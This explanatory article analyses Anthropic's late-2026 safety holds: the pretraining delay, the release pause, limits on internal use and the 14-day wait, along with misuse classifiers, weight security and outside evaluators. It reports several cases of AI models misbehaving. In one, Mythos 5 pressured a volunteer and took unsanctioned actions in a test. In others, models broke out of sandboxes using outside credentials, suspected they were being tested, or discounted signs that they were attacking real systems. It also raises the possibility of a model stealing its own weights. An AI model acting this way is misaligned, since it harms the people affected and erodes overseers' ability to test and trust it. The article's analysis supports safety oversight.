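An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began in training. The spokesperson added that the hardest safety work still lay ahead and that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The quoted reply neither confirmed nor denied that the company's strongest models were hard to contain. The spokesperson did say that Anthropic had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. The company had therefore made at least one such decision before Axios published the employees' fears, six days before Amodei announced the pretraining delay.

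## What Anthropic announced on November 30, 2026

In the November 30 essay, Amodei outlined a federal law on frontier AI and listed what Anthropic was already doing without one. He called these measures first steps towards following such a law voluntarily. He still thought that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI. But he was convinced that developers needed to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period safely.

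Four of Anthropic's measures impose delays or restrictions, at different stages of a model's life. The six-week figure applies only to the pretraining delay.

| Hold | What Anthropic holds back | Length | Stated reason | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress |
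| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | No fixed length | Misuse classifiers fall short of what more capable models require | Better classifiers |
| Limit on internal deployment | Full use of one unnamed frontier model inside the company | Not stated | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls | Not stated |
| 14-day wait | Use of each new frontier-advancing model for capabilities research | 14 days after training | To take a small step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement | The end of the 14 days |

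### The pretraining delay

As quoted by StanislavKrym, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently decided" to require a higher standard of alignment and security for the next generation of models than it had at the time. It therefore moved the start of pretraining from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, gave the same dates and reasons. Lotz (2026) reported the same reasons and a delay of at least six weeks in the Axios article *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

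Amodei gave only the months, November and January. A delay of exactly six weeks would run from November into January only if Anthropic had planned to start on November 20 or later. If it had planned to start on November 1, the delay would be at least two months.

Amodei published the essay on the last day of November, when the planned start had passed or was at most hours away, so he was disclosing a hold already in effect. If Anthropic had planned to start on November 20, ten of the 42 days had already passed.

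That timing makes the delay hard for outsiders to check, because they have no published original date to compare with the new one. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was just a normal gap between training runs. Another replied that Amodei had spoken so publicly that an employee would surely blow the whistle if the company was using the delay as cover to race ahead. That is a fair argument against an outright lie, but it doesn't help much with the first commenter's worry. If Anthropic's schedule already had some slack, everything Amodei wrote would be true and employees would have nothing to expose.

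The evaluators inside the company are better placed to judge. Johnson names METR, SecureBio and Accenture as three of the organisations that supply them. With access like an employee's, they might notice if a large pretraining run began early, but they would need the old schedule to say how far the delay had set Anthropic back.

Of the two stated purposes, security better explains the choice of stage, because the defences have to be ready before there are any weights to steal. Alignment explains it only partly. TechCrunch's report, which Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) quotes at length, lists cleaning the pretraining data and cleaning the reinforcement learning environments as the alignment tasks for the period. The data has to be clean before pretraining starts, but the environments aren't used until post-training, so staff could have kept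 cleaning them while pretraining ran.

The extra weeks may still help with the environments, if only because the same people will have more time. Anthropic can't use the time to find faults in the new model, which it hasn't begun to train.

January is also only the earliest date, since Amodei wrote that Anthropic could delay further "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The company will judge its own progress, and outsiders cannot measure whether it is "satisfied". An extension would be reasonably good evidence that the standard is real, but a start in early January could mean either that the work went well or that the company had set itself an easy target.

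### The release pause

The pause on general release covers models that Anthropic has already trained or is close to finishing. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying that the company had recently "paused the general release of new frontier models (pushing back some model launches)". The pause will last until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers. No end date is set, so it could end before Christmas or run well past the start of the next pretraining run.

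The pause is narrower than some headlines suggested. Customers can still use every model they had before, and the pause, as quoted, covers only *general* release of *frontier* models. Anthropic could therefore still offer a new Mythos model to vetted organisations or launch a small Haiku model without breaking it.

Amodei did not name the launches that slipped. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, confirms that some did, but neither that article nor the other coverage identifies a model or gives an original launch date. The three unreleased models on Kaplan's charts are obvious candidates, especially the one from November that scored well above Fable 5.2. But a model can appear on an internal chart without ever having been scheduled for launch, and some of these may have been research models that Anthropic never meant to sell.

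It is also unclear whether the pause began before or after Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 on November 9, because Amodei wrote only "recently". The simplest reading is that it began afterwards, since Fable 5.2 was a new frontier model on general release and would otherwise have been an unmentioned exception. This reading also fits his stated reason, that the classifiers were not yet at the standard that "more capable models require", which suggests he meant models more capable than those already on sale.

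Anthropic might instead have stopped all launches in October, then released Fable 5.2 once the classifiers were good enough for that model, while holding back stronger models. In that case, Fable 5.2 would be one of the delayed launches.

The timing of the pause affects how to judge Anthropic. If the pause began after November 9, it was at most three weeks old when Amodei announced it and had done Anthropic little harm. If it began earlier, Anthropic made an exception for a flagship model ten days before its shares began trading, and it should explain why the classifiers were adequate for that launch.

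### Limits on use inside the company

Amodei wrote in a single sentence that Anthropic had "delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model" and restricted its use while staff continued testing and strengthened monitoring and controls. He didn't name the model or say when this happened. He used the past tense, so the limits may already be over.

He was probably referring to a later model rather than the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview in February, because he offered the limit as an example of a costly delay, and a one-day delay is unlikely to be costly. The employees who spoke to Axios in November had described unreleased models that were hard to contain in internal tests, and such models would need stronger monitoring and controls. But nobody has publicly connected those models to the limit.

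*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Amodei's more precise wording of the 14-day rule, which applies to future models. Once Anthropic has trained a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Anthropic adopted the rule "as an experiment", and Constantin adds that the period may grow longer. Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

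According to TechCrunch, Amodei acknowledged the gap but argued that even a short wait gives researchers more time to study a new model before it contributes to the next one. The pretraining delay cannot provide time for this study because the model does not exist yet. Two weeks is not long to study a model, especially if it can detect when someone is testing it.

The rule also leaves a good deal to Anthropic's judgement:

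- **When training ends.** Staff can start using an early version of a model, as they did with Mythos Preview in February. Amodei's wording starts the clock "after training" and doesn't say whether researchers may use an unfinished version before then.
- **What counts as an advance.** A new Claude model might beat every earlier Claude model and still trail a rival's best. Whether it "advances the frontier" then depends on whose frontier Amodei meant. It also depends on the measure, since pretraining loss, as Kaplan points out, misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning.
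- **Which uses the rule covers.** Employees may use the model for safety research, and apparently for ordinary work too. A good deal of ordinary work at an AI company helps with the next model in some way, so Anthropic will have to decide where capabilities research begins.

Despite these gaps, the wait may slow AI progress more than the pretraining delay does. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model to compare the two. The AI Futures Project, a research group, uses this model to study the automation of AI research. In the model, the pretraining delay pushed back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate. The 14-day wait pushed back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

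The wait has a larger estimated effect than the pretraining delay because it would apply again to every new frontier-advancing model and would keep the most capable model out of the research that speeds up everything else. The pretraining delay happens once, and Anthropic's other research continues during it. But Lifland's figures for the wait assume that a developer keeps it up for the whole period in which AI takes over AI research. Anthropic has promised only an experiment, and most of the benefit would disappear if it dropped the rule after one model. The ranking is more reliable than the exact numbers, which depend on a model of events that haven't happened yet.

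### How the press arrived at a six-week hold on release

The Associated Press and Axios used "training" in their headlines, and Lotz listed the paused launches separately. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) specified that the delay applied to pretraining, not to all of Anthropic's research and development.

Other coverage was less specific about which stage was delayed. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, left pretraining out of the headline but specified it in the summary for search engines. The radio station WWNC also left out "at least". The summary of its *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model To Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026) has Anthropic "delaying its next AI model by six weeks". That phrase isn't exactly false, but most people know AI models as products, so they take a delayed model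 to mean a delayed launch. Even Constantin, who described the holds correctly and separately, did so under a headline that seems to promise a new Claude model in January.

Some outlets then explicitly reported a delayed launch. At 10:14 on Monday morning, Eastern time, AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic delays its next AI model* (2026) summarised a Bloomberg report by writing that Anthropic had "put off releasing its next AI model", and advised software teams to expect it later. Nolan's story for Fortune, published 19 minutes later, opened with Anthropic "pumping the brakes on the release of its next AI model", but the next sentence reported that the company had pushed back *training* by at least six weeks. The article doesn't mention the misuse classifiers, so the release pause in its headline seems to refer to the training delay.

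Johnson's article, from early that afternoon, treats two models as one. Johnson writes that Anthropic is delaying a model's public release, limiting employees' use of it, and giving its researchers six more weeks to develop protections for it. These can't all be true of one model, because the six weeks apply to a model that Anthropic hasn't trained, and employees can't use an untrained model. Johnson also quotes Amodei's sentences about the release pause and the internal limit, and neither includes a number of weeks.

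Other reports correctly said that Anthropic had paused releases. CNN's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) and AppleInsider's *Anthropic pauses advanced AI model release to enhance safety & security* (2026) both led with the pause. Crossmap News' *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026), which passes on a story from the magazine WORLD, also correctly reported that the pause lasts until Anthropic has better systems for flagging harmful use.

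The six-week delay and the stopped release are separate events, but readers could easily confuse them because by Monday evening there were accurate stories about each, both based on the same essay. A reader who thinks the release was delayed by six weeks will expect a new Claude model in January, when the delayed model will at best be starting its training. That reader may also wrongly think that the delayed model is already finished.

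### The encryption rumours and the denial of an incident

Amodei's essay followed a weekend of rumours about the company. He wrote that the pretraining delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents", or to a credible concern that one had occurred. He said Anthropic had acted proactively to hold itself to a higher standard.

The rumours were that an AI company, Anthropic in most versions, had found a way to break RSA-2048, an encryption standard that protects much of the internet. *Anthropic Preparing Announcement About Its Encryption Discovery* (Tangermann, 2026) recounts that Elon Musk added to the rumours by posting that he had heard the same from a "few people". The Information's *Why Anthropic's Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* describes the clues that came before the findings: vague social media posts by employees, researchers who claimed to have seen the results,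 and alarmed talk among cryptographers. If a Claude model had broken RSA, Anthropic would have had an urgent reason to secure the model's weights, and Amodei's word "proactively" would have been misleading.

The papers Anthropic published later that Monday dealt with lattice cryptography, a newer family of methods that cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. They did not support the rumour, because RSA rests on a different problem, the difficulty of factoring very large numbers. Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026) reports that unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical method of attack. Anthropic tested the method and found that it could not threaten widely used security schemes in practice. A cryptographer at MIT said that the attack would need quantum computers "larger than the Earth".

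Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets*, dismissed the announcement as a "nothing burger" and credited the rumours with Monday's rise in Anthropic's share price. Fortune had linked an early rise of about 7% to Amodei's essay. The shares closed up 15.9%, but the rumours and the essay were both circulating that day, so it is impossible to tell from the price which one investors were reacting to. The shares held their gains on Tuesday morning, after the results were out, which is weak evidence against the rumours being the main cause.

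The dates also support Amodei's account. Anthropic's spokesperson had mentioned a pretraining delay to Axios by November 24, several days before the weekend of the rumours. If that was the same delay, the rumours can't have caused it.

Anthropic must have known earlier about the research behind the rumours, though, and that research could have influenced the decision without making Amodei's statement false, since a discovery in mathematics is not a security incident. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post argued roughly that as models produce cryptographic results that intelligence agencies probably care about, the case for keeping their weights from China grows stronger. That would fit the purpose Amodei gave, but no published evidence shows that the research played a part.

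Amodei's denial covers only the pretraining delay. Anthropic paused releases because it had found a weakness in its classifiers, and Amodei didn't explain in the quoted sentence what prompted the internal limit. Most plausibly, no new incident forced the delay, but the summer's break-ins had helped convince Anthropic that its existing standard was too low. Anthropic blamed those break-ins on its own operational security and faults in its models' conduct, and it now wants to use the six weeks to improve security and alignment.

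## The staff moved to safety work and what they have to finish by January

Many of the people who will do this work used to make Claude more capable. In the months before the announcement, Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models for users). Nolan reported that on November 30 more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were still moving. Constantin says some of Anthropic's most senior capabilities leads are among them.

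Rojas describes the first group's move as "for the indefinite future". Neither Rojas nor Nolan says how long the second group's move will last. Gangwar places it within the six weeks of the delay, which might suggest that it ends in January. Neither move is necessarily permanent, since Anthropic can reassign its staff at any time.

These reports don't include the total number of technical staff, so the share being moved is also unclear. Moving 100 people would be 10% of a technical staff of 1,000, or about 3% of a staff of 3,000. Amodei mentions only that the company has recruited "thousands of candidates" since its founding.

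The reassigned teams suit the work. Inference engineers know the machines that hold the weights, and pretraining staff know the data that needs cleaning. Reinforcement learning staff probably built some of the defective practice environments that Anthropic now wants to repair. But they all need time to learn their new jobs, and on November 30 the earliest possible start of pretraining was a month away.

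Anthropic has also lost experienced safety staff. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) described leaving in late August to join METR and argued that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. The transfers work against that pressure, but a capabilities engineer who arrives in December can't immediately replace an experienced safety researcher.

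### Protecting the weights

Stealing a model means copying the files that hold its weights onto a machine the developer doesn't control. An outsider might break into the company's network directly or through a supplier's software. An employee might copy the files for money or under threat. The thief would still need powerful chips to run the model, but would avoid the cost of training it.

Anthropic can't lock the files away, because it has to load them onto the machines that train and run the model. Each machine has software that may contain flaws, and people who maintain it. But the files are large and take time to copy, so limits and alarms on outgoing data give staff a chance to stop a theft in progress.

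Claude itself might even steal the weights. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security among the measures meant to block harmful actions by a misaligned model. A model that works on the company's systems could in principle try to copy its own weights or help someone else do so.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A security issue can be anything from an outdated program on one laptop to a direct route to the model weights, and neither Constantin nor Gangwar breaks the figure down by severity or says how many other issues remain open. Without those details, the figure is weak evidence about how safe the weights are now, though it is good evidence that Anthropic searched hard.

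Some of this work probably began before the six-week delay, although Gangwar dates the fixes to the delay itself. Even if the delay began on November 1, Anthropic would have had to fix more than 600 issues a day to reach that total by the end of the month. Claude can find flaws very quickly, but Project Glasswing's partners had learned that checking and fixing them takes much longer.

Gangwar also reports that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters to protect its models from theft. These may matter more than the 18,000 fixes, because they limit what an intruder can reach after getting past another defence. A flaw in the payroll system is much less dangerous if that system has no connection to the model weights. If the clusters are ready by January, Anthropic can keep the next model inside them from the first day of pretraining.

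However much it fixes, Anthropic cannot prove that it has closed every route to the weights. It could instead decide which attackers its defences must stop, and hire skilled people to imitate them. In June it conceded that a determined and well-funded state might still reach them. A January standard that covered only criminals and careless employees would be far easier to meet than one that included such states.

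### How misuse classifiers work

The release pause isn't tied to January, so staff who move to safeguards may finish their classifier work before or after the next training run begins.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the method Anthropic's researchers use. They write plain-language rules for what Claude may and may not provide. A language model uses the rules to generate many example requests and answers, and the researchers train the classifiers on these. One classifier reads the user's request. Another reads Claude's answer as Claude writes it and can cut it off partway through.

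In the researchers' automated tests, attempts to trick an unguarded Claude model succeeded 86% of the time. With the classifiers, 4.4% succeeded. The classifiers raised the share of ordinary traffic that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a version that reduced both the refusals and the added computing. In this version, a check that needs little computing screened every exchange and passed only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which read the request and the answer together. It refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

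Even small error rates matter because harmful requests are rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose users send 10 million requests and 100 of them are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones would stop 95 harmful requests. It would also block about 50,000 harmless ones, or more than 500 for every harmful request it stops.

Anthropic could make this classifier stricter, so it blocks anything slightly suspicious, or it could build a better one. The table continues the invented example.

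| Invented classifier | Harmful requests stopped | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 95 | 5 | About 50,000 |
| Same classifier, stricter setting: catches 99%, wrongly flags 2% | 99 | 1 | About 200,000 |
| Better classifier: catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.05% | 99 | 1 | About 5,000 |

The stricter setting stops four more harmful requests and blocks about 150,000 more harmless ones. Anthropic could switch to it in an afternoon, but building the better classifier takes research, which is presumably why the release pause has no fixed end. A wrongly flagged user usually still gets an answer from a weaker Claude model, which reduces the harm. But the errors fall mostly on biologists and security professionals, who ask legitimate questions that resemble dangerous ones.

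A catch rate is also a poor guide to how well a classifier stops someone who keeps trying. If each rewording of a harmful request has an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who tries 20 versions has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and Anthropic can ban an account after the first few, but a universal jailbreak could work nearly every time for everyone who learns it.

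As models become more capable, each harmful answer that gets past the safeguards is more useful to an attacker, so an error rate that was tolerable for Fable 5 may be too high for its successors. In the October post that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons.

Anthropic had already set a public target to develop, by January 1, 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks that at least matched the combined efforts of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met the target on October 6. It had built an automated attack system and compared it with bounties run against its biological weapons classifiers between April and September.

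The achievement gives Anthropic a better way to find holes in a classifier, but it doesn't settle how few holes a classifier may have before a launch. The target covered only chemical and biological weapons, not hacking. The new system may have exposed the weaknesses that led to the release pause, though that is a guess from the dates.

### Alignment tests and a model that suspects them

According to Anthropic's *Alignment* page, the company's alignment researchers develop the methods, practice environments and data used to train Claude's conduct. They also test whether the training worked and build oversight meant to limit the damage if it didn't.

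The summer's results show why Anthropic wanted more people on both jobs. In the British test that ended with Mythos 5 pressuring a volunteer, the model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had switched off the cyber safeguards that Fable 5 has. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The UK AI Security Institute no longer enables internet access by default in such tests.

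Mythos 5.2, released in November, did much better than Mythos 5 on a different test. Anthropic put the models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed environment) and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives rates of 39% for Mythos 5, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low.

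However, Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model's real-world behavior harder to predict. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

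In a hypothetical set of 1,000 test scenarios, a model misbehaves in 31, a rate of 3.1%, and suspects a test in 960. If suspicion doesn't affect its behavior, 3.1% is a fair estimate of how often it will misbehave outside tests. But the overall rate would also be 3.1% if all 31 failures were among the 40 scenarios in which it didn't suspect a test. In that case, it would misbehave more than three-quarters of the time when it believed the situation was real.

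This example combines figures from two different tests, and a model that considers a possibility hasn't necessarily concluded that it is true. Researchers can compare how the model behaves when it shows signs of suspicion and when it doesn't, but if it is suspicious 96% of the time, they have very few unsuspicious cases to compare.

A model that almost always suspects it is being tested might also cause harm directly, by damaging something real during ordinary work because it thinks it can do no harm. Claude models made a similar mistake in the summer's break-ins, when they discounted evidence that they were attacking real systems.

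Monitoring real use therefore complements testing, and it is one of the four areas gaining staff. The August risk report describes automated checks that review records of Claude's work afterwards, and measures that can stop an action before it takes effect, such as sandboxes, code review, and classifiers that block actions inside the company. Checks that run afterwards can find a pattern of bad conduct, but they come too late to prevent an irreversible action.

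### METR's review of the August risk report

Anthropic's argument that misalignment poses little risk rests on eight claims in that report. The company considers it "very unlikely" that any of its models has severe, undetected misalignment that affects its conduct everywhere. If one did, Anthropic thinks its own defences would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends mainly on the claim that no such model exists.

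Anthropic bases that claim partly on its experience with earlier Claude models and partly on its alignment tests. Both kinds of evidence could be weaker for the next generation. The report's stated limitations include the possibility that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A large new pretraining run is the kind of step that could produce a sudden change.

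METR assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on October 20. Its best guess was that the risk from the models Anthropic had in July was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

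This agreement is less reassuring than it sounds. If limited ability keeps the risk low, each more capable model removes some of that protection, and the alignment work has to replace it. Anthropic could repeat the August assessment in January with the same methods and get the same answer even if the next model were more dangerous.

METR also learned of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, which led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a good reason to move more staff to monitoring, but it also means outsiders who read only the public report would have been too optimistic.

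Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Their verdict was unfavourable, which at least makes it more credible than a favourable one would have been under the same terms.

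### Who decides in January

Anthropic will decide for itself whether it is "satisfied" enough to begin pretraining. The published accounts of Amodei's essay mention no score or list of finished tasks that defines the word. A company can be satisfied with its progress even when the remaining risk is high.

Anthropic's published rules are little help, since the company has dropped its promise to stop on its own. Calvin, the critic to whom Amodei replied in October, also complained that Anthropic's supplementary compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployments. According to Constantin, Anthropic said a few weeks before the November essay that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Amodei's condition for the January start doesn't mention that threshold.

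His proposed law would be stricter. As Lifland quotes it, the law would require companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks each time they began training a new frontier model, and would let the government block training that posed an unacceptable risk. Anthropic could meet the first requirement in January by publishing such an assessment before it starts training. Gangwar reports that the company plans risk assessments for internal training. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but he would still rather give the government the power to block training than trust companies to weigh their own risks.

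The evaluators inside Anthropic can inform the decision. Six METR employees have had desks, company equipment and access to internal tools at Anthropic's offices since October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given up its veto over their conclusions under the new terms. Anthropic can still require redactions of sensitive material, but METR may disclose that redactions were made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

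Anthropic's other two evaluators are SecureBio and Accenture. SecureBio specialises in biological risks, which matter most for the misuse classifiers. Accenture, a consulting firm, will work through its AI business, Faculty, to attack models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Both Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

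Accenture's financial interests make the arrangement awkward. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent and specifies that they shouldn't own shares in the company they examine. But as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic pays Accenture, and admitted when it announced the deal that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has its own reasons to want AI companies to look safe.

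In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered with a flat no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and also objected that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it had.

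Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic announced the new terms. METR's critical findings since then suggest that its social ties haven't stopped it from publishing criticism. But the point about authority still holds, because METR can publish an objection to the January start, but nothing in the announced terms would let it stop the run. Six people also can't check everything that more than 100 newly moved staff are doing.

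Access alone won't settle what the evaluators should measure. Irene Solaiman, who heads policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported wider doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence. Anthropic acknowledged in its Accenture announcement that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. METR could still tell the public in January which security and alignment tasks Anthropic had set for the delay and which it had finished.

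## What the delay does to Anthropic's release schedule and its lead

The pretraining delay affects a model that was months from launch, so customers are unlikely to notice the delay this winter. Rojas noted that Anthropic's current models stay available. The release pause could leave a gap in the schedule much sooner, because it holds back models that Anthropic has already trained or nearly finished. How soon depends on how often the company usually launches models.

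### Claude's launches in 2026

| Model | Launch in 2026 | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | February | Everyone |
| Mythos Preview | April 7 | Vetted organisations |
| Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | Between April 7 and June 9 | Everyone |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 9 | Everyone (Fable), vetted organisations (Mythos) |
| Opus 5 | Between June and September | Everyone |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 1 | Everyone (Fable), vetted organisations (Mythos) |
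| Opus 5.5 | September | Everyone |
| Haiku 5.5 | October | Everyone |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November 9 | Everyone (Fable), vetted organisations (Mythos) |

The September 1 date comes from an unofficial guide. 机器之心, using Anthropic's own charts, dates Fable 5.1 to August, perhaps because the charts show when Anthropic finished each model.

Anthropic's four launches of its most powerful models came 63, 84 and 69 days apart, an average of just over ten weeks. Including smaller models, the company has launched roughly one a month since June.

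At the same spacing, the next Fable model would arrive between January 11 and February 1, 2027. On December 5, only 26 days had passed since Fable 5.2 was released. If the release pause ends by early January, the gap between Fable models may look normal to outsiders, even though Amodei wrote that some launches had slipped.

### How far a late start moves a launch

A launch slips by the full six weeks only if every later stage has to wait for pretraining to finish and then takes as long as planned. If pretraining takes three months, and post-training and testing take another three, moving the start from November 20 to January 1 moves the launch from May 20 to July 1.

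The launch delay could be shorter than six weeks. If cleaner data and repaired practice environments save two weeks of post-training, the model launches only four weeks late. If the misuse classifiers for such a strong model aren't ready until August, customers get it in August with or without the pretraining delay. The launch delay could also grow if the engineers who would have done the post-training are still busy with security work when it is due to start.

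In Kaplan's charts, Fable 5.2 has a pretraining loss of 0.237. An unreleased internal model dated August has almost the same loss, 0.238, but a lower score for general ability. Anthropic may therefore have finished most of Fable 5.2's pretraining by August and spent the next three months on post-training and testing. This is a guess from two numbers, but if it is right, a model whose pretraining starts in January will reach the public in May at the earliest, even if pretraining takes only a month.

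Any shortage of new Claude models before then will therefore come from the release pause, or from ordinary trouble with models that already exist.

### Improving Claude without a new training run

Anthropic can keep improving those models in the meantime. The table gives some of the figures that 机器之心 took from Kaplan's charts. Lower loss is better, and so is a higher score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

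| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

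The score rose by 4.7 points from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 with almost no help from pretraining, since the loss barely moved. It rose by about as much, 4.8 points, from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, when the loss fell a good deal. Two steps are not much evidence, but they suggest that Anthropic could produce another normal-sized upgrade without starting a new pretraining run.

Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which span June 2024 to February 2025, are an older example of this. They had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities" but no upper bound.

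Some pretraining may also be going on. In a reply to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov says he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI both give existing models further pretraining after the first run. He guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with more pretraining. The delay, as StanislavKrym quotes it, applies to "the pretraining of our next model". If Nesov is right, Anthropic could keep pretraining its older models through December without breaking its commitment.

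How much the delay matters depends on where Anthropic's recent progress came from. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist writes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread still running in late 2026, that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models made the same shift about a year later, and nostalgebraist suspects the cause was the same. If so, much of Anthropic's current pace of improvement comes from a kind of training that the delay does not affect.

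That explanation is incomplete, because Anthropic's pretraining also improved quickly. The loss fell from 0.279 in February 2025 to 0.250 by April 2026 and 0.225 in November. A long stop in pretraining would probably hurt, but six weeks is short enough for post-training to make up much of the difference.

Relying on post-training may be less safe, though. Kaplan compared four models that had gone through post-training at the same time. An automated audit scored each for misaligned conduct, where lower is better. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67, so the models with the strongest pretraining behaved best. Kaplan called this preliminary, and Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested, which may have improved its score. But if the pattern holds, a company that spends the six weeks improving older base models through post-training is working with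 models that are harder to align.

### The computing power a training run needs

Kaplan also argued that models have improved in recent years more because of better algorithms than because of larger training runs. According to 机器之心's summary of the post, he thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations on any one run, even if it set no limit on the speed of its research. If he is right, delaying one run slows a company much less than stopping its research would, and Anthropic has not stopped its research.

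A rough calculation shows how small such a run can be. A hypothetical cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of that speed, would finish 10^26 operations in 29 days and nearly one and a half times as many in six weeks. If Anthropic had set aside a cluster like that for the delayed run, it could have used the six weeks to train another model the size of most 2026 Claude models, or to run experiments on the same scale.

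Those experiments could be very valuable. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. The spare machines could also serve customers. In June, Anthropic was so short of capacity that it had to ration Fable 5.

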